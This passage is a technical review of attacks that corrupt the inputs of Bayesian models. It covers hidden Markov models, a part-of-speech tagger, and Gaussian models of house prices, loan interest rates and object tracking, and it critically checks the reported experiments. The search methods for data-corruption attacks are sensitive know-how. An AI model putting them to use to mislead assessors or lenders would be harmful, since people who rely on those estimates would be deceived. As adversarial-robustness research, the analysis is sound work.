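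The results for each version of the heuristic also come from the best of six settings, chosen using the same problems being reported. The results therefore probably overstate the heuristic's performance a little.

### Sampling attacks and scenarios together

The third method, augmented probability simulation, goes back to Bielza, Muller and Rios Insua (1999), in *Decision Analysis by Augmented Probability Simulation*. It turns the search for the best attack into a sampling problem. Let $\omega$ be a scenario and $p(\omega)$ its probability under the attacker's beliefs. The attacker treats the attack $z$ as if it were random too, and defines a joint distribution

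$$\pi(z, \omega) \propto u(z, \omega)\, p(\omega).$$

Summing over all scenarios gives each attack a probability proportional to its expected utility $U(z)$, so the best attack turns up most often. All utilities must be positive because they act as probabilities.

The attacker can't draw from this distribution directly, but can run a Markov chain, a series of random steps whose long-run frequencies match it. Caballero and colleagues use a chain that holds one current attack and $H$ copies of the scenario, each with its own parameters and pattern of successes. The chain alternates between two kinds of step.

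The Metropolis step updates the scenarios. For each copy, the attacker draws new transition probabilities from the prior and recomputes the utility $u$ of the current attack. The new values replace the old ones with probability $\min(1, u_{\text{new}}/u_{\text{old}})$, so scenarios in which the current attack has high utility tend to stay. The attacker then does the same for the emission probabilities, the starting probabilities and the pattern of successes.

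The Gibbs step updates the attack one position at a time. For each symbol that could go in the position, the attacker keeps all the other symbols fixed, computes the attack's utility in each of the $H$ copies, and multiplies these utilities together. The attacker then picks a symbol with probability proportional to its product and moves on to the next position.

One pass through the sequence requires computing a utility for every combination of position, symbol and copy. With 30 positions, 30 symbols and 500 copies, that takes 450,000 runs of the victim's inference.

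At the end, the attacker discards the early steps and takes the most frequent attack. In a long sequence, few attacks may appear more than once, so Caballero and colleagues suggest taking the most frequent symbol at each position separately. This shortcut can fail when two attacks are nearly tied. In the small model, forging the third and fourth symbols was almost as good as forging the second and third. Suppose a chain spends 40 percent of its time on each of these attacks and 20 percent on forging all three symbols. The second and fourth symbols are then each forged 60 percent of the time, and the third is always forged, so the shortcut returns the attack that forges all three, which the chain visited least.

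### Flat expected utilities and the power H

Caballero and colleagues warn that Monte Carlo error can hide the best attack when many attacks have nearly the same expected utility. They therefore argue for augmented simulation, which lets the attacker magnify the best attack's small advantage.

A single copy gives no such advantage. Attacks with expected utilities of 0.505 and 0.500 are drawn in a ratio of 1.01 to 1, and it would take well over 100,000 independent draws to tell which is more frequent. Muller also notes that flat surfaces require unreasonably large samples.

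The remedy is to use more copies. Because the copies are independent under the prior, the expected value of a product of utilities is the product of the expected values:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\prod_{h=1}^{H} u(z, \omega_h)\Bigr] = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(z, \omega_h)\bigr] = U(z)^H.$$

The chain then visits each attack in proportion to the $H$-th power of its expected utility. Muller points out that averaging the $H$ utilities would not have this effect, because the expected value of the average is just $U(z)$. The second column below shows how many times the chain should visit the better of the two attacks for each visit to the other.

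| Copies $H$ | Utilities 0.505 and 0.500 | Same utilities plus 9.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.0005 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 1.65 |

The last column shows a weakness in the argument. Adding 9.5 to every utility changes no decision, since the gap is still 0.005, but it cuts the preference at 1,000 copies from a factor of 21,000 to a factor of 1.65. The attacker would need about 20,000 copies to restore the original preference. The preference depends on the gap relative to the overall level of utility, and that level is arbitrary.

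This matters for hidden Markov models because their utilities can be negative. Caballero and colleagues write that suitable scaling makes them positive, but multiplying by a positive number leaves a negative utility negative, so the attacker has to add a constant. In one of their larger problems, the sequence has 30 symbols, and a full unit of belief offsets the penalty for altering 20 of them. If the penalty for one change is the unit of utility, altering all 30 to no effect yields −30, so the constant must exceed 30. An attack that is one unit better than doing nothing is then favored by a ratio of only about 31 to 30 per copy. The attacker could use a smaller constant by ruling out attacks with many changes beforehand.

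Distribution disruption poses a further difficulty because the utility must be bounded, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence has no upper limit. A copy with an unusually large divergence can stay in place for many steps, because the Metropolis step rarely accepts a move to a much lower utility.

The chain can also get stuck on one attack. In the earlier invented example, attacks B and C are tied. B yields 0.5 against every model, while C yields 0.8 against Model 1 (probability 0.4) and 0.3 against the others. The chain should therefore spend half its time on each. But while it is at C, the Metropolis step favours scenarios in which C yields more, so on average 64 of 100 copies contain Model 1, compared with 40 while the chain is at B. With 64 such copies, the Gibbs step moves from C to B about once in 120,000 attempts. The number of such copies fluctuates, so the chain switches attacks more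 often than that, in about 1 percent of steps overall. With 1,000 copies it switches less than once in a trillion steps, and the attacker gets whichever attack the chain is stuck on.

The same obstacle arises when one attack really is 1 percent better. With 200 copies, the chain in this example still switches about once in 3,000 steps, but a 1 percent lead gives the better attack odds of only about 7 to 1. With enough copies to raise those odds to 21,000 to 1, the chain no longer switches. If two attacks do equally well in each scenario, the chain moves between them easily, but an attacker who compares averages on common scenarios can also tell them apart with little noise. So the pairs that are hard for plain averaging tend to be hard for the chain as well.

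### Conditions for convergence

*Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* (Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions under which the most frequent decision converges to the best one for a fixed number of copies. Among other conditions, utilities must be positive and have finite expected values, and the rule that proposes new decisions must be symmetric, meaning that it is as likely to propose B from A as A from B.

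Muller, Sanso and De Iorio (2003), in *Optimal Bayesian Design by Inhomogeneous Markov Chain Simulation*, change the chain as it runs to keep it from getting stuck early. Their procedure is closely related to simulated annealing. In the version that Caballero and colleagues use, the number of copies grows during the run. The limiting distribution identifies the best decision. If several decisions tie for best, the distribution is spread evenly over them under certain conditions.

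One of these conditions is that the number of copies increases slowly. For a decision with $p$ components, Muller's 1998 review uses a theorem by Geman and Geman to show that the number of copies after $t$ steps may not exceed about $\log t/(p\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest expected utility. With 30 positions and a $\Delta$ of 1, the chain would have to run for about $10^{26}$ steps before it could use a second copy. No attacker can run a chain for that long, so the guarantee offers little assurance about a 20-minute run.

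In practice, Muller advises adding copies only until the sampled decisions cluster tightly and then averaging them, rather than following a formal annealing schedule. This suits Muller's example of how much water to release from two reservoirs, but symbols are only labels, so the average of symbols 3 and 5 has no meaning. Where good decisions don't cluster, Muller sees no alternative to formal annealing. *Bayesian-optimal design via interacting particle systems* offers another partial remedy. It uses a population of "particles" to explore a surface with several peaks, while annealing concentrates them near the peaks.

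There is some evidence that augmented simulation saves time when the answer must be precise. Ekin and colleagues compared it with plain Monte Carlo in a game where a defender and an attacker each choose a number between 0 and 1 and the defender's expected utility is fairly flat. Plain Monte Carlo took 0.007 seconds to find the best choice to within 0.1, and augmented simulation took 0.240 seconds. To find it to within 0.01, plain Monte Carlo took 13.5 seconds and augmented simulation, using up to 6,000 copies, took 2.5 seconds. This advantage may not hold for hidden Markov models. In the game, the probabilities of the outcomes depend on the players' choices, and plain Monte Carlo drew new samples for every pair of choices. An attacker on a hidden Markov model can test all attacks on the same scenarios instead of drawing new ones for each attack.

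Ekin and colleagues also give an example in which it made little sense to resolve a near tie. An organisation chooses among ten levels of protection, and level 8 comes out slightly ahead of level 9. The researchers recommend extra copies to confirm the lead, but these would only identify the best choice under the assumptions made about the attacker's preferences and chances of success, which were too uncertain to decide between the two levels. When the researchers varied those assumptions 10,000 times, level 8 was best in 25 percent of cases and level 9 in 42 percent, and choosing level 8 lost up to 42.5 percent of the best expected utility. When they included the organisation's uncertainty about the attacker in the calculation, level 9 was best.

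### Similar damage with one change or with 26

Caballero and colleagues tested their methods on four larger models. The first had 30 states, 30 symbols and 30 time steps, and the other three each had two of these numbers reduced to 10. They generated each model at random and drew the true symbols with equal probability rather than from the model. The attacker's prior was again correct on average and precise, and 95 percent of changes succeeded. They ran each method 10 times, with time limits from 15 to 1,200 seconds.

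They tested five methods: random-greedy enumeration, the network heuristic with tree search, the network heuristic with annealing, and two versions of augmented simulation. One version of augmented simulation starts its chain with few copies. The other starts at the 500th step of the same schedule, so its chain has many copies from the beginning. They report that the many-copy chain and the network with annealing reached comparable expected utilities, the chain usually sooner. On the 30-step sequences, the few-copy chain and the network with tree search did not find valuable attacks. Random-greedy enumeration was consistently worse than the best methods.

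The table below shows the average results after 1,200 seconds for distribution disruption on the largest model. One unit of divergence is worth three changes to the attacker, so the last column is three times the divergence minus the number of changes. This value is zero if the attacker leaves the data alone.

| Method | Divergence achieved | Symbols changed, of 30 | Attacker's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
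| Chain with many copies | 2.14 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Network with annealing | 2.21 | 13.6 | −7.0 |
| Chain with few copies | 2.22 | 19.6 | −12.9 |
| Network with tree search | 2.28 | 22.4 | −15.6 |
| Random-greedy enumeration | 2.20 | 26.3 | −19.7 |

All five methods did almost the same damage, but one used a single forged symbol and another used 26. Four of the five gave the attacker a worse average result than doing nothing. The figure for the network with annealing doesn't fit the report of comparable utilities, but it is an average of ten runs and may include both good and bad ones. The pattern was similar for state repulsion on the same model, where the many-copy chain lowered the victim's belief by 0.172 with about one change and the network with tree search lowered it by 0.174 with about 22.

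These gaps in utility are far too wide to be near ties, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that Monte Carlo error hides the best attack. It does show that the number of copies matters, since the two chains differ only in that number. A likely reason is that bad attacks are so numerous. There are about $6 \times 10^{33}$ times as many ways to change 20 symbols as to change one. If the attacker adds 30 to every utility, each copy roughly doubles the weight the chain gives the one-symbol attack in the table relative to a typical 20-symbol attack. On this rough count, the chain needs more than 100 copies to offset the difference in numbers.

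A simpler method might have worked as well. The attacker could start from the clean sequence, score all 870 possible single changes on one fixed set of scenarios, make the best change, and repeat until no change improves the score. With 1,000 scenarios, the first round would take 870,000 runs of the victim's inference, about as many as two passes of a chain with 500 copies. The paper doesn't compare the chain with this method, so it is unclear how much of the chain's success comes from augmented simulation and how much from revising one symbol at a time.

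The effect of the model's size is also hard to isolate. The methods performed worst on the 30-step sequences, which is consistent with the huge number of possible attacks. But only the two models with long sequences have as many symbols as states, and there is just one random model of each size.

### Separating unknown parameters from failed changes

Caballero and colleagues used a model with 20 states, 20 symbols and 20 time steps to vary the precision of the prior and the success probability separately, which they had not done in the small experiment. The table gives the average damage from the many-copy chain, measured as the shift in the victim's belief for attraction and repulsion, and as the divergence for disruption.

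| Success probability | Precision of the prior | State attraction | State repulsion | Distribution disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10,000 | 0.266 | 0.329 | 2.057 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 0.247 | 0.330 | 1.364 |
| 0.75 | 10,000 | 0.133 | 0.266 | 1.603 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 0.127 | 0.259 | 1.082 |

For state repulsion, the attacker's knowledge of the parameters hardly matters. The attack changes one symbol in all four conditions, and the drop from 0.329 to 0.266 is about what one would expect when that change succeeds 75 percent of the time instead of 95. For state attraction, the lower success probability halves the damage, both because more changes fail and because the attacker attempts fewer of them (about two instead of three). The less precise prior reduces the damage by only 5 to 7 percent.

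For disruption attacks, the lower success probability again reduces the effect by about a fifth, but the less precise prior reduces it by a third. A better search would probably not recover that loss, because all five methods lost between 34 and 37 percent when the success probability was 0.95. The likely cause is the distortion seen in the small model, where a vague prior exaggerated the divergence from forging a rare symbol. Here the attacker probably chooses symbols to suit those extreme cases, and so does less damage to the actual victim. This is the paper's clearest evidence that not knowing the parameters can lead an attacker to choose a worse attack, even when the prior is right on average. However, it comes from one random model, and the loss might be larger or smaller in another.

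We can learn little from path attraction here, because changes to the data were penalized so heavily relative to their effect that the many-copy chain made none in any condition.

### Changing one word of a news text

The target in the last experiment is a model that assigns parts of speech to words. Its hidden states are 29 grammatical tags, and its symbols are the 300 most frequent words in a public dataset. Each text has 30 words, so there are about $2 \times 10^{74}$ possible texts. Caballero and colleagues trained the victim's model on the dataset and gave the attacker a precise prior centred on that model. They used the network heuristic with annealing because it works better with a large vocabulary. They ran the search 10 times for each problem, for up to 9,000 seconds each time, on an Apple M2 computer.

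The text concerns six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. In the state-attraction problem, the attacker wants the victim to tag the fifth word, "six", as a singular proper noun. The best attack replaces it with "u.s.", which raises the probability of that tag by 0.77. The authors compare this to the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers. But an adversarial image still looks like the original object to a person, whereas "u.s." is a proper noun, so the victim tags the new word correctly. The attack would still mislead anyone who relies on the tags to learn about the original text.

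The utilities reported for the four goals are on different scales. State attraction counts one probability, whereas path attraction adds up a rescaled Viterbi probability for each of the 30 words, so its utility of 10.08 doesn't mean that it succeeded better than state attraction, which scored 0.68. It is fairer to compare each utility with that of leaving the text unchanged, which can be calculated from the reported figures. The comparison below gives the effect a weight of 2 and each changed word a penalty of 1.

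| Goal | Reported utility of the attack | Utility of the unchanged text |
|---|---|---|
| State attraction | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| State repulsion | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Distribution disruption | −0.59 | 0 |
| Path attraction | 10.08 | 24.3 |

The attacker gained only from state attraction. In state repulsion, the victim already gave the unwanted tag a probability of just 0.07, so removing it could not offset the penalty for changing a word. In disruption and path attraction, the heuristic changed about 23 and 22 words respectively and left the attacker worse off than with the original text. Scoring the unchanged text among the candidates would have exposed both failures.

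The reported shares of changed words are also unreliable. For state attraction, the share is 0.13, or about four words, but the published text differs in only one word. The utility of 0.68 is also consistent with one change ($2 \times 0.84 - 1$). For state repulsion, the share is 1.0, which would mean the attacker changed every word, but a utility of −0.14 is possible only if they changed none.

Caballero and colleagues conclude that an attacker with an ordinary computer can corrupt such models effectively without knowing their parameters. In this case study, the results support this conclusion for one of the four goals.

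## Gaussian models of house prices, loans and moving objects

An attacker who corrupts the input of a hidden Markov model has to search a huge number of possible sequences. In a Gaussian model, the data are real numbers, and the attacker can change each one by any amount within some limit. The search then becomes a standard optimisation problem, which makes it easier to see how the attacker's uncertainty affects the choice of attack. Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues test such attacks on house prices, interest rates and the track of a moving object.

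### Why the objective is quadratic

The victim treats a set of quantities as jointly Gaussian, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each one varies and how strongly they move together. The victim observes some of the quantities, $Z$, and wants to infer the others, $Y$. Given the observed values $z$, the victim's beliefs about $Y$ are again Gaussian, with mean

$$\mu_{Y|z} = \mu_Y + B\,(z - \mu_Z), \qquad B = \Sigma_{YZ}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1},$$

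where the subscripts on $\Sigma$ pick out blocks of the matrix. $B$ contains regression coefficients, which give the change in each estimate when an observed value rises by one unit. The covariance of these beliefs, $S$, is the same whatever the victim observes. An attacker who replaces the true values $z'$ by $z$ therefore moves the centre of the victim's beliefs by $B(z - z')$ and leaves their spread alone.

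The attacker's goal is distribution disruption, as in the hidden Markov study, and the measure is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the clean and the corrupted beliefs. For two Gaussians with the same spread, this is half the squared distance between their centres, measured in units of that spread:

$$D(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}(z - z')^T Q\,(z - z'), \qquad Q = B^T S^{-1} B.$$

A divergence of $D$ is equivalent to moving a single bell curve by $\sqrt{2D}$ of its own standard deviations.

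The attacker also wants the corrupted values to look plausible, so the objective includes a penalty for their distance from the values the victim considers most likely. Apart from a constant, the attacker maximises

$$w_1 (z - z')^T Q\,(z - z') \;-\; w_2 (z - \mu_Z)^T \Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1} (z - \mu_Z)$$

within the allowed limits. Unlike the count of altered symbols in the hidden Markov study, this penalty grows with how conspicuous a change is. Caballero and colleagues divide each weight by the best value the attacker could reach on that goal alone, so that the two goals are on comparable scales. In the house-price and loan experiments, the weights before this rescaling are equal.

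The penalty term is shaped like a hill and the disruption term like a bowl. If the penalty dominates, the objective has a single peak, which is easy to find. Otherwise, the objective pushes the attacker towards the corners of the allowed region, and with eleven observed values there are 2,048 corners. Finding the best attack is then NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all large instances quickly. In the house-price problem, a single peak can be guaranteed only if disruption has less than 0.004 percent of the total weight. But the problem is small, and a commercial solver returns an attack in under a second. The result is treated as an approximation because it may not be the best attack.

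### Averaging the models first, or drawing a new one at each step

A grey-box attacker doesn't know $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, so $Q$ and the penalty are uncertain too. However, for any given attack the objective is just a weighted sum of the entries of $Q$, $\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}$ and $\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}\mu_Z$, plus a constant. An average of quadratic functions is another quadratic function, so sample average approximation takes a simple form here:

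1. Draw $J$ models from the prior.
2. Compute $Q_j$, $\Sigma_{ZZ,j}^{-1}$ and $\Sigma_{ZZ,j}^{-1}\mu_{Z,j}$ for each model.
3. Average each of these over the $J$ models.
4. Solve the white-box problem once, with the averages in place of the true values.

The final problem is the same size whether the attacker draws 25 models or 10,000, because each additional model only adds one term to averages that the attacker computes beforehand.

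Step 4 still needs a good solver. Shapiro (2001) notes in *Monte Carlo Simulation Approach to Stochastic Programming* that sample average approximation is not itself an algorithm, so one must still choose a procedure for solving the averaged problem. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan (2013) note in *Monte Carlo Sampling-Based Methods for Stochastic Optimization* that the usual convergence results assume the solver finds the global optimum. When the objective has several peaks, a solver that finds only local optima can converge, as the sample grows, to a point that isn't even a local optimum of the true problem.

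The alternative is stochastic gradient ascent. The attacker draws one model, takes a small step in the direction that raises the objective fastest under that model, and then draws a new model for the next step. The sampling noise averages out over many steps, so the attacker never has to construct the averaged problem. This method is useful when the average has no compact form, as with a neural network, but it offers little advantage for a quadratic objective. Caballero and colleagues test three refined versions from deep learning (AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam), which use earlier gradients to adjust the step size.

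Their basic version rescales every gradient to length one, so a model under which the corruption matters a great deal has no more influence on the step than one under which it hardly matters. The search may therefore settle slightly away from the attack with the highest expected utility.

### Beliefs that are right on average

Even if the attacker's beliefs about $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are correct on average, the averaged problem differs from the one a fully informed attacker solves. It contains the average of $Q$, which differs from $Q$ evaluated at the average parameters because $Q$ depends on them through squares and inverses.

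With one observed and one hidden quantity, $Q = b^2/s^2$, where $b$ is the regression coefficient and $s^2$ is the residual variance. If $s^2$ is 1 and the true $b$ is 0, then $Q$ is 0 and nothing the attacker does to the observed value can affect the victim. An attacker who thinks $b$ is equally likely to be $-1$ or $1$ has the right average for $b$. But $b^2$ is 1 in both cases, so their average $Q$ is 1, and they expect disruption from a variable that has no effect. Uncertainty about $s^2$ adds to the problem, because the average of $1/s^2$ is larger than 1 divided by the average of $s^2$.

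Caballero and colleagues derive the average of $Q$ for a common prior, the normal-inverse-Wishart distribution. Under this prior, $\Sigma$ follows an inverse-Wishart distribution with scale matrix $\Psi$ and $\nu$ degrees of freedom, and $\mu$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma/\kappa$. Larger values of $\nu$ and $\kappa$ express more confidence. With $\Omega = \Psi^{-1}$ and $|Y|$ hidden quantities,

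$$\mathbb{E}[Q] = (\nu - |Y|)\,\Omega_{ZY}\Omega_{YY}^{-1}\Omega_{YZ} + |Y|\,\Omega_{ZZ}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}] = (\nu - |Y|)\,\Psi_{ZZ}^{-1}.$$

In the house-price experiment there are 15 quantities, four of them hidden. The authors set $\Psi$ to the victim's true covariance matrix and $\nu$ to 17, which makes the attacker's average covariance exactly right. The formulas then reduce to

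$$\mathbb{E}[Q] = 17\,Q + 4\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}] = 13\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}.$$

The factor of 17 means that the attacker expects at least 17 times the divergence that an attack will cause. A vague prior exaggerated the damage in the hidden Markov models too. The exaggeration need not change the choice of attack, since rescaling the weights removes most of the common factor. But the term $4\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}$ does change the problem. It rewards the attacker for moving the data in directions that are unusual under the victim's model, even if the move doesn't affect the victim's estimates, because the attacker can't rule out that it does.

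Under this prior, the remaining, linear terms of the objective also have simple averages, although the paper uses sampling on the grounds that they have no convenient expectation. The linear part of the disruption term is $-2z'^TQz$, and the attacker knows $z'$, so its average follows from $\mathbb{E}[Q]$. The average of $\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}\mu_Z$ is $\mathbb{E}[\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}]$ times the $Z$ part of $\mu_0$, because $\mu$ is centred on $\mu_0$ whatever $\Sigma$ is. An attacker with this prior can therefore write down the averaged problem exactly, without Monte Carlo error. The confidence parameter $\kappa$ drops out, so the attacker's uncertainty about the means doesn't affect the solution, but the accuracy of $\mu_0$ still matters.

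### House prices in Arizona

The first experiment uses an index of home values published by the property company Zillow. For January 2000, the index covers 11 of Arizona's 15 counties. The victim fits a Gaussian model to monthly values for all 15 counties from 2016 to 2023 and uses it to estimate the four missing values, perhaps for tax assessments. The attacker can change each of the 11 known values by up to \$15,000.

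The white-box attack pushes eight of the 11 values to the edge of their range. For example, it raises the value for Maricopa County by \$15,000 and lowers the values for neighbouring Pima and Pinal by the same amount. The victim's estimate for Cochise County rises from \$45,000 to \$75,000, and its estimate for Apache County falls from \$109,000 to \$77,000. The divergence is 255, equivalent to a shift of about 23 standard deviations. Random changes within the same limits reach a divergence of 109.

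The grey-box attacker finds almost the same attack even with very few sampled models. The eight values at the edge are identical in every run, and the other three vary.

| Sampled models | Mohave | Santa Cruz | Greenlee | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | \$85,800 | \$78,700 | \$54,600 | 256.3 |
| 100 | \$86,300 | \$78,900 | \$48,500 | 261.2 |
| 500 | \$84,800 | \$79,400 | \$49,900 | 260.8 |
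| 2,500 | \$85,400 | \$79,800 | \$52,000 | 257.2 |
| 10,000 | \$85,600 | \$80,100 | \$51,700 | 256.8 |
| White-box | \$86,200 | \$80,700 | \$51,300 | 255.3 |

The divergence is slightly higher for the grey-box attacks because the white-box attacker also cares about plausibility. With 10,000 models, the estimates for the four missing counties match those under the white-box attack to within about \$1,000, so knowing the parameters barely helps this attacker. The limits probably explain much of this. When the best choice for most values is the edge of the range, a moderate change in the objective doesn't alter that choice.

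Stochastic gradient ascent did no better than sample average approximation and took longer, with runs of 13 to 82 seconds compared with 0.4 to 10 seconds. Seven of its nine runs reached divergences between 257 and 260. The other two, both with RMSProp, reached 206 and 3.9. The worst run had a step-size setting of 0.0001 and was set to stop once the attack moved by less than 0.0001, so it probably stopped because its steps were tiny, long before it could reach a good attack.

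That failed run lowers all 11 values by \$15,000, and the victim's estimates for the four missing counties fall by between \$6,000 and \$16,000. The divergence is only 3.9 because all the prices fall together, as they often do in reality. The white-box attack moves prices in opposite directions, a pattern to which the victim's model assigns almost no probability. Its divergence is 66 times as large as the failed run's, but its total error over the four estimates is less than twice as large, at about \$79,000 compared with \$42,000. A tax assessor would presumably care about the error in dollars, not the divergence.

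### What happens when the prior is wrong

Caballero and colleagues then repeat the grey-box attack with four other priors, using 1,000 sampled models each time. The table shows the average beliefs that each prior's settings imply.

| Attacker's expected prices | Attacker's average covariance | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 258 |
| Correct | Correct, plus independent variation of about \$71,000 in each county | 58 |
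| Half the true means | A quarter of the true covariance | 310 |
| Twice the true means | A tenth of the true covariance | 38 |

Two of the four attacks disrupt the victim's beliefs less than random noise does. The authors conclude that an attacker with inaccurate beliefs produces an inaccurate attack. The formula for $\mathbb{E}[Q]$ can show which inaccuracies in those beliefs matter.

The overall size of the covariance doesn't affect the best attack, because multiplying $\Psi$ by a constant divides both $\mathbb{E}[Q]$ and $\mathbb{E}[\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}]$ by that constant. In the last two rows, the formula gives much the same matrices as in the original experiment, apart from a common factor, so the difference in the results must come almost entirely from the wrong means.

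Wrong means don't affect the disruption term, which doesn't contain $\mu$, but they mislead the attacker about which values will look plausible. An attacker who expects prices at half their true level reaches a divergence of 310, compared with 255 for the fully informed attacker. The informed attacker could have chosen the same values but didn't, so if the solver found the true optimum, the loss of plausibility must outweigh the additional disruption. An attacker who expects prices at twice their true level makes the opposite mistake and gives up most of the disruption for plausibility that the changes don't really have.

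In the second row, the means are correct but the correlations are wrong. The additional variation makes the counties look much more independent than they are in the victim's model, so the attacker can barely tell which combinations of changes the victim's model is most sensitive to. For example, this attacker raises the value for Graham County by \$15,000, while the informed attacker lowers it by the same amount.

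These errors are large, and an attacker who could look up Arizona house prices would be unlikely to get the means wrong by a factor of two. The experiment also includes no intermediate cases, so it can't show how quickly the attack gets worse as the prior becomes less accurate. In a different regression problem, *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) also finds a large loss when the attacker's data and prior differ from the victim's.

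### Interest rates on loans

In the second experiment, the victim estimates the interest rate on a loan from seven facts about the borrower, using data from the lending platform Lending Club. The attacker may change each fact by up to 10 percent. The borrower earns \$90,000, has a credit balance of \$38,767 and wants to borrow \$28,000. One of the other facts, as OpenIntro's *loans_full_schema* defines it, is the percentage of the borrower's credit lines on which they were never delinquent, here 92.9. (The paper lists this percentage and the loan amount in the opposite order, but only this order fits the data.)

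The limits allow the attacker to change the estimated rate only slightly. The white-box attack lowers it from 12.7 to 12.1 percent, with a divergence of 0.007. The last column below converts each divergence into an approximate change in the rate, using the white-box result as the scale.

| Attack | Credit balance | Percent never delinquent | Divergence, in ten-thousandths | Change in rate, percentage points |
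|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | \$38,272 | 102.2 | 70 | 0.6 |
| 25 models | \$34,890 | 91.7 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 100 models | \$34,890 | 95.6 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 500 models | \$34,890 | 94.7 | 6.9 | 0.2 |
| 2,500 models | \$42,644 | 94.7 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 models | \$34,890 | 94.4 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Random noise | \$36,101 | 100.3 | 47 | 0.5 |

With 2,500 sampled models, the credit balance jumps from the bottom of its allowed range to the top, and with 10,000 it jumps back. Caballero and colleagues write that the solutions converge as the number of samples grows, though they also name the credit balance as one of the values that vary. Most of the attack does converge, with income, the two credit limits and the loan amount practically the same in every run and the percentage settling near 94.5. The change in credit balance matters to the victim, since the attack from 2,500 models produces about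 a sixtieth as much divergence as the attack from 10,000.

Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan explain that, in such cases, the estimated best value converges to the true one as the sample grows, and the solution approaches the set of optimal solutions. If that set has more than one member, the solution can keep moving between them. In their example, a seller chooses how much stock to order, and any amount between 2 and 3 is optimal. With samples of 10, 30, 90 and 270, the computed solutions are 2, 3, 3 and 2, respectively.

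The attacker's prior explains why the two ends of the range are nearly tied. For a regression with coefficients $\beta$ and residual variance $\sigma^2$, the matrix $Q$ is $\beta\beta^T/\sigma^2$. The authors centre the coefficients on their true values with covariance $\sigma^2 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and give $\sigma^2$ an inverse-gamma distribution under which $1/\sigma^2$ averages 2. It follows that

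$$\mathbb{E}[Q] = 2\,\beta\beta^T + I.$$

The first term depends on how much the attack changes the interest rate. The second is the squared distance between the corrupted and the true data, with each variable measured in its own units (thousands of dollars or percentage points). For the white-box attack, the first term contributes about 0.7 to the expected disruption and the second about 230. The grey-box attacker therefore mostly tries to move the data far from its true values, almost regardless of which variables influence the rate. The top and bottom of the credit balance's range are equally far from the true value, so only the plausibility penalty and the tiny first term can favor one over the other.

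The attacker could avoid the jump without drawing more models, because the averaged problem has an exact form in this experiment too. Using that form would show which end of the range has the higher expected utility, but the problem would still have little to do with the victim's interest rates.

The paper attributes the gap between the white-box and grey-box attacks to the difference between $\mathbb{E}[Q]$ and $Q$, and describes the attacker's beliefs as centred on the true model. That holds for the coefficients, but apparently not for the residual variance. If a change of 0.6 percentage points produces a divergence of 0.007, the victim's residual standard deviation must be about 5 points, so the variance is about 25, whereas the attacker's prior for it has a mean of 0.67. Because the experiment combines a correct but vague belief about the coefficients with a wrong one about the variance,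 it doesn't cleanly show what an attacker loses through ignorance alone. The paper infers that such an attacker would gain from an insider at the lender. That could still be true, but in this case the attacker could also gain a lot by choosing a more sensible prior, since public loan data would show that interest rates vary by several points.

All five grey-box attacks also disrupt the victim's beliefs less than random noise does, and even the most disruptive has only about a seventh of the effect. The paper argues that noise doesn't account for plausibility and that every attack beats it on the full objective. This comparison is fair for the white-box attack ($-0.004$ against $-0.011$). But the paper scores the grey-box attacks on the attacker's averaged objective and the noise on the true one, so those scores can't be compared and don't show whether the grey-box attacks are better than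 noise.

The noise and white-box attacks both set the share of credit lines on which the borrower was never delinquent above 100 percent. A bell curve has no upper limit, so the plausibility penalty treats 102.2 percent as only mildly unusual, but a simple range check would reject it. This impossible value may account for some of the two attacks' advantage over the grey-box ones.

### The track of a moving object

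In the last experiment, an object moves across a plane at a roughly constant velocity. The victim infers its true positions and velocities from a sensor's imperfect reports of its position at 11 points in time. The Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking, uses the same model. The attacker may change each reported coordinate by up to 10 percent of its value in one version and 50 percent in another. Because the object starts near zero, the attacker can hardly alter the first readings, but can shift the last one east or west by about 2 units in the first version and 10 in the second, compared with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the sensor's own error.

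The grey-box attacker doesn't know the object's average starting position and velocity, or any of the variances in the model. Their beliefs are again correct on average, except that the reciprocal of each variance averages twice its true value. $\mathbb{E}[Q]$ has no simple formula here because $Q$ depends on several unknown variances at once, so sampling is necessary. Caballero and colleagues sample 1,000 models.

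The white-box attack changes with the weight given to disruption. At a weight of 0.1, the corrupted track stays close to the true one. At higher weights, the attacker distorts either the path or the speed. For example, with changes of up to 10 percent and a weight of 0.9, the object appears to follow a similar path but stop much earlier, so it seems slower than it is. The grey-box attack pushes the track further north and less far east at every weight, and only the size of the shift varies with the limit on the changes. The paper suggests that disruption may dominate the grey-box objective even at a weight of 0.1, or that the two goals may conflict less in the grey-box setting. It compares the tracks only by their shape and reports no divergences, so the grey-box attack is clearly different but not necessarily weaker.

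Research on related forecasting models often considers only informed attackers. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows both the forecaster and its detection system, and who seeks the most damaging signal that does not raise the alarm rate. Like the white-box studies described earlier, it makes this assumption to cover the worst case. The tracking experiment suggests that a less informed attacker may distort the data quite differently, so a defender who studies only the worst case may not learn what such an attack looks like.

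## Deleting and duplicating training records to steer a Bayesian analysis

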